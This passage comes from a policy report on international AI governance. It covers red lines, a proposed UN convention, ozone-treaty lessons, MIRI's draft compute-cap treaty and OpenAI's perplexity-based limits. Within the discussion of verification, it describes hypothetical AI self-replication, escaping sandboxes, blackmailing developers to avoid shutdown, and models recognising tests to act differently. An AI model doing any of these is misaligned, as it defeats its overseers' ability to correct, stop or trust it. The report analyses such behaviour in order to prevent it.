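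A notice helps only if the other side believes it, and a government that had attacked on purpose could blame a rogue agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. They expect an innocent government to give notice 90 percent of the time and a guilty one to send a false notice 30 percent of the time. Their estimate should then fall to about 8 percent if a notice arrives and rise to about 64 percent if none does. Silence looks suspicious when a working channel exists, so an innocent government has a reason to use the channel even without a legal duty.

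The effect depends on both sides having used the channel often enough to know what normal reporting looks like. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly before anything goes wrong. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but insists that it must not "drift toward global governance". He would probably accept routine exchanges about recent incidents, but almost certainly not a binding duty to report them, verified by inspectors.

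## Red lines and a United Nations framework convention

Most governments have no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing, although a foreign AI agent can break into their hospitals and banks too. A campaign of scientists and former politicians wants all states to ban a short list of AI uses and behaviours, which it calls red lines. Singapore has suggested starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad duties and institutions and to which governments add detailed protocols later.

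### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers but no national government.

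The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples, several of which concern mass violence. States might prohibit handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, or using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. They might also prohibit AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, copy themselves without permission, or cannot be shut down immediately.

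The organisers hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, would produce a list of red lines. They also hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Representatives of 170 countries attended the dialogue, but by late November governments had not agreed on a list. The next session will be in New York in 2027 (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*), after the end-of-year deadline.

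The campaign has made some progress. It held six workshops in five countries, and the same six risks came up each time, including loss of control, autonomous weapons, and help with biological or nuclear arms. But governments can agree that a risk is unacceptable long before they agree on what counts as a violation.

### A test for a use and a test for a behaviour

A red line on use restricts people, such as the officer who sends out a weapon, while a red line on behaviour restricts how the AI system itself may act. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, gives the example of a model that must refuse to help with biological weapons even if a user orders it to. The post argues that developers should have to prove before release that their systems will comply, as operators of nuclear power stations must, because punishment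 cannot reverse a permanent loss of control.

A model cannot be a party to a treaty, so drafters would have to turn a rule about its behaviour into a duty for the state. The treaty might forbid parties to permit the release of a model that has not passed a test set out in an annex. A state would then violate the treaty if it permitted such a release or failed to require the test.

For a use, take the ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The same drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, so inspectors would need records more than they would need the drone. A test might work like this:

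- The army gives inspectors a list of all its strikes with such weapons in the past year, and they compare it with the munitions missing from its stores.
- The inspectors choose 60 strikes at random.
- Within 72 hours, the army produces a tamper-proof record of what the operator saw in each case, who approved the target and when.
- If more than two records are missing, the state is in violation, whatever the reason.

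Under the last condition, inspectors need not prove what happened in any single strike. Suppose an honest army loses 1 percent of its records in combat. If one missing record counted as a violation, the army would fail inspection 45 percent of the time. If two missing records were allowed, it would fail about 2 percent of the time. An army that also made 5 percent of its strikes without approval would still fail about 70 percent of the time, far above the 11 percent chance of detection needed to deter a mildly tempted state in the first section's example. The main weakness is access, because few armies at war would show foreigners what their drone operators see.

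The OECD post describes one behaviour, self-replication, as easier to define than "power-seeking", because an inspector can identify the act of copying. It is harder to tell whether a system is seeking power when it obtains more computing capacity for a harmless task that its user gave it.

The call's example would ban systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation. Any agent that can read its own weights and rent a server may have that capability, so the ban could cover many ordinary products. A narrower rule would apply only to a model that actually starts a copy of itself on a machine that its operator has not approved in writing.

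To test this, inspectors could put the model on a network disconnected from the internet and give it its own weights, passwords for spare computers, and a long task. In some runs, they would tell it that the operator was about to shut it down. If it made no unapproved copies of itself in 300 runs, they could be 95 percent confident that it does so less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions. But at a rate just below 1 percent, an agent that runs a million times could still copy itself thousands of times. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, inspectors would need about three million runs with no unapproved copies.

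More runs would not help if the model detected the test and behaved differently elsewhere. Users also search for "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, so its average behaviour is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can make it do. The OECD post concludes that developers of many current systems probably could not prove compliance and would have to redesign them. A treaty that required such proof would stop the release of many leading models. Governments might instead accept a weaker test, such as 300 runs without a violation and a month of attacks by hired experts, knowing that a pass would not prove the model safe.

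A rule on copying would also miss other dangerous behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would have violated it only if they had also copied themselves. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, suggested other limits in September 2026, when he said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Inspectors could test for escape by building a second sealed network around the first. To test for blackmail, they would have to stage a convincing threat of shutdown and give the model something to blackmail with, and the result might depend on the details of the scenario.

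### Why the Council of Europe's convention does not fill the gap

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a law journal article, describes it as the first global treaty of its kind. The treaty requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a remedy when AI violates their rights.

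Its third article excludes most of the activities relevant to mass violence. The convention does not cover national defence, so it does not apply to a loitering munition. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. An intelligence service could therefore build an agent to attack another country's power grid without violating the convention. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy, so the convention would probably cover a test that released agents onto a hospital's network.

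Article 16 of the convention only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on AI that is incompatible with human rights, so a government that considered the question and decided against one would have complied. The OECD post is wrong to say that the convention includes a moratorium. The United States signed the convention in 2024, under President Biden, but China did not.

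### What Singapore and the Bridgetown summit proposed

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states must explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan considered it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the UN's telecommunications agency.

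Balakrishnan offered no draft, so the convention's exact requirements are unknown. If it followed earlier framework conventions, it would first oblige states to cooperate, exchange information and attend regular meetings. Almost no government would violate these duties by accident, and few would gain much by doing so deliberately. Limits on AI would come later, in protocols that each state could refuse to join.

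Finland and Norway had launched a more detailed appeal five days earlier, backed by 22 leaders. They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original supporters.

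António Guterres made the next appeal at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. He asked governments to draw up within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The Berliner Zeitung adds that states would report serious incidents across borders.

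None of this would bind a state. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* paraphrases the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying before the summit that the framework is "not a treaty or regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. The summit did not cover military AI, though Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

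President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The red lines campaign lists Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech.

China is friendlier to international institutions than the United States is. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but supporting a new organisation does not commit it to any particular limit. The two countries took opposite positions at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend the Bridgetown summit, but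 the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had made a commitment there.

### How the ozone treaties made joining pay

The best precedent for starting with general duties is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By the 1970s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It obliged them to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate in research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

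The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, thirty months after the convention. Its parties agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by 1998. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weighted each chemical by the damage it does, so a party was in violation if its weighted total exceeded the limit.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could also vote by qualified majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, and the new limits bound every party without another round of ratification. By 1992 they had replaced their original target of halving CFCs with one of ending almost all production in rich countries by 1996. A treaty on AI would need some procedure like this, because its tests would soon be out of date.

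The United States had good reason to join regardless of what other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the limits would cost and save the country up to 2165, with most of the savings coming from preventing deaths from skin cancer.

| Choice | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US limits CFCs alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
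| All parties limit CFCs | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

Estimates over such a long period are uncertain, but even if the estimated benefit of acting alone were ten times too high, the actual benefit would still be more than six times the cost. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma in the sense used in the first section, because it would have lost by cheating even if nobody had noticed.

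Poorer countries had less to gain, and some were just starting to make refrigerators in large numbers. The protocol gave them three reasons to join. It banned parties from importing CFCs from non-parties, and later from exporting CFCs to them or buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it met the same limits. Developing countries with low CFC consumption got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

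A simple model with invented numbers shows how these measures worked together. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country $c=4$ and brings it a benefit of $b=1$. If it stays out, it loses trade worth $t=5$ multiplied by $s$, the share of world trade that is inside the treaty. It should join if

$$b + ts \ge c.$$

The state therefore joins once $s$ reaches 0.6. A ten-year delay, with future amounts discounted at 5 percent a year, reduces its net cost from 3 to about 1.8, so it joins once $s$ reaches 0.37. If the fund also pays an amount worth 1 today, the threshold falls to 0.17. Each new member then raises $s$ for the states still outside.

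The protocol also dealt with the risk that no state would want to ratify first. It took effect only when at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so early members knew the trade ban would hurt states that stayed out.

The historical record fits this account, although we cannot separate the effects of each measure. China and India had refused to join without financial help, and the parties agreed to enlarge the fund if the two countries joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, also joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade ban. Every member of the United Nations is now a party.

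The parties mostly treated violations as problems to solve. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs, the parties limited its exports, and donors paid to close its factories. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that many violations come from a lack of means. The trade ban also supports Downs and colleagues, because it let the parties punish countries that refused to take part.

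### Where the comparison with ozone fails

Companies could replace CFCs. The American manufacturer DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market would pay for them, and it stood to profit from selling them. Companies can also comply with some AI red lines by selling a substitute, such as an agent that asks permission before copying itself or a biology model that refuses to work on dangerous pathogens. But an army that expects its radio links to be jammed has no comparable substitute for an autonomous drone.

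No army depended on CFCs to win a war. Armed forces did use related chemicals, halons, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but they could keep using existing stocks. For autonomous weapons, however, *Global, selective, or both?* cites an American government commission's argument that the United States cannot give them up alone while its enemies keep them. The paper concludes that only global agreements are useful against an AI arms race, since one country's weapons give the others a reason to build their own. Cutting CFCs helped even if some countries never joined, because every tonne kept out of the air reduced the damage.

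CFCs also leave evidence that can be measured from other countries. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and researchers later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Sensors in a neighbouring country cannot detect that a government has skipped a safety test or copied a model's weights.

Some recent proposals resemble the ozone treaty's incentives. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that AI companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed that call. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot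 meet basic safety requirements. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, would have her government buy only models it can switch off.

Such conditions could influence companies that want to sell abroad, even if their governments refuse to join a treaty. But an army with its own model needs no foreign customers, and customs officers cannot stop people from downloading open weights. A country that excluded the leading American and Chinese models might also have to use worse ones while its competitors did not, whereas a country that refused refrigerators containing CFCs could buy others. The threat is therefore credible only if a large group of buyers makes it together.

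Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a goal of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The Berliner Zeitung reports that the summit's declaration names no donors. The fund would help poorer countries test models in their own languages, but there is not yet a treaty duty that donors could tie the money to. The ozone fund paid parties to do what they had promised to do. Unless the AI fund sets a similar condition, it will give governments little reason to accept limits.

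The climate treaties show that a framework convention can fail to lead to effective limits. Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but the United States never ratified the first protocol with binding limits. Global emissions have risen a lot since 1992. The ozone framework succeeded because its protocol soon gave states good reason to accept limits, but a framework for AI could just as easily produce only annual meetings.

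### A ban on AI cyberweapons

Elias Carayannis and John Draper would skip the general framework stage for one class of weapon. They have drafted a fifteen-article Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its parties would promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire cyberweapons, or weapons based on AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The draft accompanies a wider Universal Global Peace Treaty, under which states would give up war with each other and refer breaches to the United Nations.

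The central promise copies the BWC's verbs but omits its test of peaceful purpose. This is a serious omission because defenders use attack software too. A bank may hire a company to break into its network to find weaknesses before criminals do, using the same code that an intelligence service would use against a power station. The treaty would therefore need a purpose test, with the usual difficulty of proving intent. The second category is also hard to apply because experts disagree on how to recognise AI that matches human intelligence.

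Carayannis and Draper use a theory called conforming instrumentalism to explain why states would obey. It comes from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who used British and American archives to study why the two governments joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. He found that they acted partly from self-interest, but that officials also worried about public opinion and their country's standing as a civilised state. Carayannis and Draper expect governments to join their treaties for the same mix of reasons, since fewer people would die in wars and refusing would look bad.

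The theory plausibly explains why states join treaties. The parties to the mine ban behaved in much this way, and even Ukraine, under invasion, promised to investigate its own use of mines. But Mantilla's evidence is about signing and ratifying treaties, which governments do in public, whereas they can violate a ban on cyberweapons in secret. Social pressure works only when others can identify the violator, and investigators often struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack.

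Carayannis and Draper add the condition that the treaty must not be so demanding that self-interest overrides the wish to conform. Their own convention probably fails this condition. The United States, China and Russia all have military or intelligence units that break into foreign networks, and the convention would require them to give up their tools without a reliable way to check that their rivals had done the same.

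## A draft treaty that caps AI training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train an AI model. Unlike Carayannis and Draper's ban, this limit would not depend on judging how intelligent an AI system is. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as "the most likely outcome" of building ASI with present methods.

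A cap on AI training mainly addresses future systems that might escape human control or give weapon makers better advice. It would do almost nothing about autonomous weapons, because software that recognises a tank probably needs far less training than the draft's lowest limit.

### What the draft forbids

Parties may not develop or deploy ASI, and they must prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. The draft defines ASI as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector can safely test for that, so if somebody trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission, the parties presume that the aim was ASI. Under the biological weapons treaty an accuser has to argue about purpose, but under this draft an accuser only has to show that the training exceeded the limits without permission.

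The main limits are compute thresholds:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ operations.
- Nobody may use more than $10^{23}$ operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who plans to use more than $10^{22}$ operations must get approval first.

Companies had trained models above the first limit before the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$. The draft would let people keep using all of these models.

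A developer seeking approval for a training run must submit its training code, let inspectors see its data and use only techniques from an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse. The treaty's technical body can allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

The draft also requires governments to account for the chips. It covers any cluster, or linked set of chips, with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must move all such clusters to declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update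 the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

The proposed timetable allows two years to find the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Many governments would therefore submit an incomplete register without intending to cheat, and the treaty would need a way to tell them apart from governments that were hiding chips.

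The research limits cover new methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover ways to spread a training run over many small sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body decides which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Parties may not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

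States outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chip-making machines. They could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centres, though the authors suggest members could stop this too.

### Enforcement by two governments

A party that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the party can turn to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection, require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may sabotage or attack the forbidden project.

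A party can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rule, so North Korea could keep its nuclear equipment and materials when it withdrew.

The procedure is much weaker against the two council members, the United States and China. The council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, so either government can veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. The United States and China would have to rely on their inspectors in each other's declared data centres, on their spies, and on the threat to act without the council's approval. The treaty would therefore have to be self-enforcing between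 them, meaning that each prefers to comply given what the other will do if it cheats.

They would also have to react quickly. By the authors' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform $10^{24}$ operations in under three hours. A government could lock the inspectors out, take the full five days to explain itself and then use the further day it has before it must admit a new team. By then the data centre could have done about 50 times the permitted amount of training.

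### Why the authors chose a number

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before the training happens. The number of operations is much easier to estimate in advance. A common rule of thumb starts with the number of parameters that a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). It multiplies this by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

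$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.48\times10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}.$$

An inspector could do this calculation from the developer's plans and stop the run before it starts, without proving what the developer intended. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar numerical limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads.

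The count doesn't include the use of a finished model. Letting a model reason for longer, or running thousands of copies at once, can make it more powerful with no further training. The authors accept that governments would also have to control the use of models if an existing model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. As of August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that any model could substantially speed up the creation of ASI.

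That judgement is harder to defend now. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that one of its models could help well-resourced attackers. A treaty that capped training from 2027 would let companies keep running these models, and the longer governments wait, the more dangerous the permitted models will be.

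### How the cap ages

Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a training run of fixed size can produce an ability that would have taken $g^t$ times as many operations at the start. At $g=3$, a run at the legal limit would, after three years, match an initial run 27 times as large.

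The future rate could be higher. An employee of METR, which tests AI models, believes that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A single discovery can also make a big difference. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

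The table compares three possible rates. The lowest assumes that a ban on research works well but not perfectly. The last column shows how long it would take before 16 H100s could achieve in about a week what needs $10^{24}$ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a fixed run after three years | Time until 16 chips can match today's cap in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.7 times | 25 years |
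| 3x | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 16x | 4,096 times | 20 months |

The week-long run in the last column would be legal if the limits stayed the same. It would not exceed $10^{22}$ operations, so nobody would have to approve it, and its 16 chips would be too few to require registration. This is why the authors, who want a halt that could last for decades, think the treaty must also restrict research.

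To keep up with progress, the technical body can test models that developers train under the treaty. If the models are more capable than expected, the body's director can lower the limits immediately. But the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto approval. Scher and colleagues present this consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But as training methods improve, a fixed cap permits more capable models each year, so a government that wants a weaker treaty only has to block the next reduction. It might be better to lower the cap automatically, for example to a third of its level each year, unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged.

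Even an automatic cut to the cap could not work for long. The threshold for registering chips would have to fall with the cap, and if it fell threefold each year, it would drop from the equivalent of 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and eventually home computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

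### Why a state might join

Scher and colleagues rely most of all on fear of losing control. A simple model with invented payoffs shows how much fear a government would need to hold back. Two rivals can either hold back or race to build superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 10. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of a race gets 20 and the other state gets 4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A catastrophe gives both −100 and is equally likely whether one state races or both do.

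| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 14 | 6.4 | −1.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | −6.4 |

At a 5 percent risk, a state does better by racing while its rival holds back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at about 8 percent. At 10 percent, a state does better by holding back as long as its rival does the same, which makes it an assurance game. Two governments that believed the risk was 10 percent would therefore both want the treaty to work, but each would need to be about 78 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself, because holding back alone is the worst outcome.

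The draft therefore offers assurance as a second reason to join. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme and receive everything the technical body learns.

The other two reasons are that members can keep their chips and go on running existing models under supervision, and that outsiders lose their supply of chips and may face sanctions. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and gives examples of former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

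### What would move three governments

The United States would have to join mainly out of fear of a catastrophe. It already has the leading models and the chips, and the authors admit that their plan gives up the American lead. President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" and his remark that "Whoever wins SI wins" suggest that he values winning highly and thinks a catastrophe unlikely. So far his government has relied mainly on the AI companies' voluntary accord. If further incidents changed his mind, the main issue would become assurance that China would comply.

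China would gain more. It would have equal standing with the United States on the Executive Council, and sales of AI chips between members would normally get approval. This would undo much of the American export policy that China's foreign ministry called "economic coercion" in November. But Washington could still veto sales of chipmaking machines, and the research ban would stop Chinese engineers from developing better chips. China would get chips now but lose much of its chance to become independent of foreign suppliers. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain "under human control" is compatible with a training cap but does not commit him to one.

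A state with no AI industry, such as Barbados, would give up very little. The council members pay the treaty's regular budget. The cap would also reduce a danger that would remain even if Barbados bought models it could switch off, as its prime minister wants. However, the council can amend the treaty without the other members' consent, so Barbados could be bound by rules it had opposed. Small states also disagree about the goal. Singapore's foreign minister, for example, considers it too late to call for a halt.

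The threat of losing chips would matter more to a country with large data centres but no advanced chip factories, because it could not easily replace its ageing chips outside the treaty.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capabilities

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They also want developers to prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing.

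OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability $p$ that it assigns to each token before seeing it. The logarithm of perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token in position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower $L$ means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest models are as uncertain as someone choosing between fewer than 2.3.

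Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a shared limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. One such milestone could be a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

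A perplexity limit would stay effective longer than a compute threshold as training methods improve. If the limit were 0.70, a developer who found a way to reach that score with a tenth of the operations would still have to stop there. The METR employee whom thezvi quotes prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, though he is not sure that it is exactly the right measure. Tying the limit to monitoring also gives companies a reason to invest in monitoring, because improving it would let them continue training.

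But perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can make the model much more capable without improving the score. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 has a similar score to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

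The scores are also hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* lists problems that Pachocki acknowledges, including differences in companies' training data and test texts. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A treaty would give developers an incentive to make their models look worse, perhaps by leaving out training text that resembled the test.

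Measurement errors would matter more as models improved. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, but Pachocki expects small changes near it to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He expects new abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If two laboratories' scores for the same model differed by 0.02, inspectors could not tell which side of that range the model was on.

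Monitorability is the standard closest to what governments care about, but it is the hardest to turn into a rule. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will always require some judgement. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, so a model might be easy to monitor only during the test.

A limit on capabilities would follow the danger more closely than a limit on inputs, but it would be much less certain whether somebody had broken it. Drafters could combine the two by having inspectors use the number of operations to decide which training runs need approval, and then use capability and monitoring tests to decide whether a run may continue. MIRI's draft already does some of this, since its technical body may test models and pause a run that shows worrying abilities.

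InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI does describe a problem that governments also face, the lack of assurance about what others are doing. It says it paused training of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

### Objections to a halt

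Many people doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify such a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more and the rest gave a lower figure. They argue that governments don't accept anywhere near a 10 percent risk of extinction in other fields, and that a halt would also reduce dangers such as misuse and mass unemployment. That should persuade a government that believes the risk is 10 percent. But in the model above, a government that puts the risk below about 2 percent would prefer a race to a halt, so no amount of inspection would make the treaty attractive to it.

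The research ban would be the hardest part of the draft for governments to police. The authors answer that the top AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be essential. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work, and whistleblowers could get asylum. There are precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, and in 1975 biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

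These measures might well stop a large laboratory. But the authors concede that work on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI. A count of people also leaves out AI systems that do research. A company could legally run an approved model and ask it for better training methods, and the authors admit they do not know how hard such use would be to monitor.

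The research rules are also less clear than the training cap. Suppose a hospital's engineers find a way to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual number of scans. This is medical research, which the draft encourages, but the same method might make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The technical body would have to decide whether the engineers may publish it, and other governments could easily disagree.

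The leader in AI would give up the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so the United States would lose a fairly short lead. That lead would matter more if AI greatly accelerated AI research, which Pachocki thinks could happen as soon as 2027. Scher and colleagues also suggest introducing the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and data about chips and adding the limits later. This would be easier to accept, but it would also give the leader more time to extend its lead before the cap took effect.

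Critics can also object that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by putting chips in monitored sites and keeping researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a controllable superintelligence, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reason to want public control of AI, but a weaker reason to give so much of that control to the United States and China. As safeguards, the authors propose openness, narrow powers and multilateral controls. Their text allows the council to admit more members, but only if both countries agree.

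## Verification by chips and by treaty-following AI

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centres, close to some of both countries' most valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Why inspection can sink a deal

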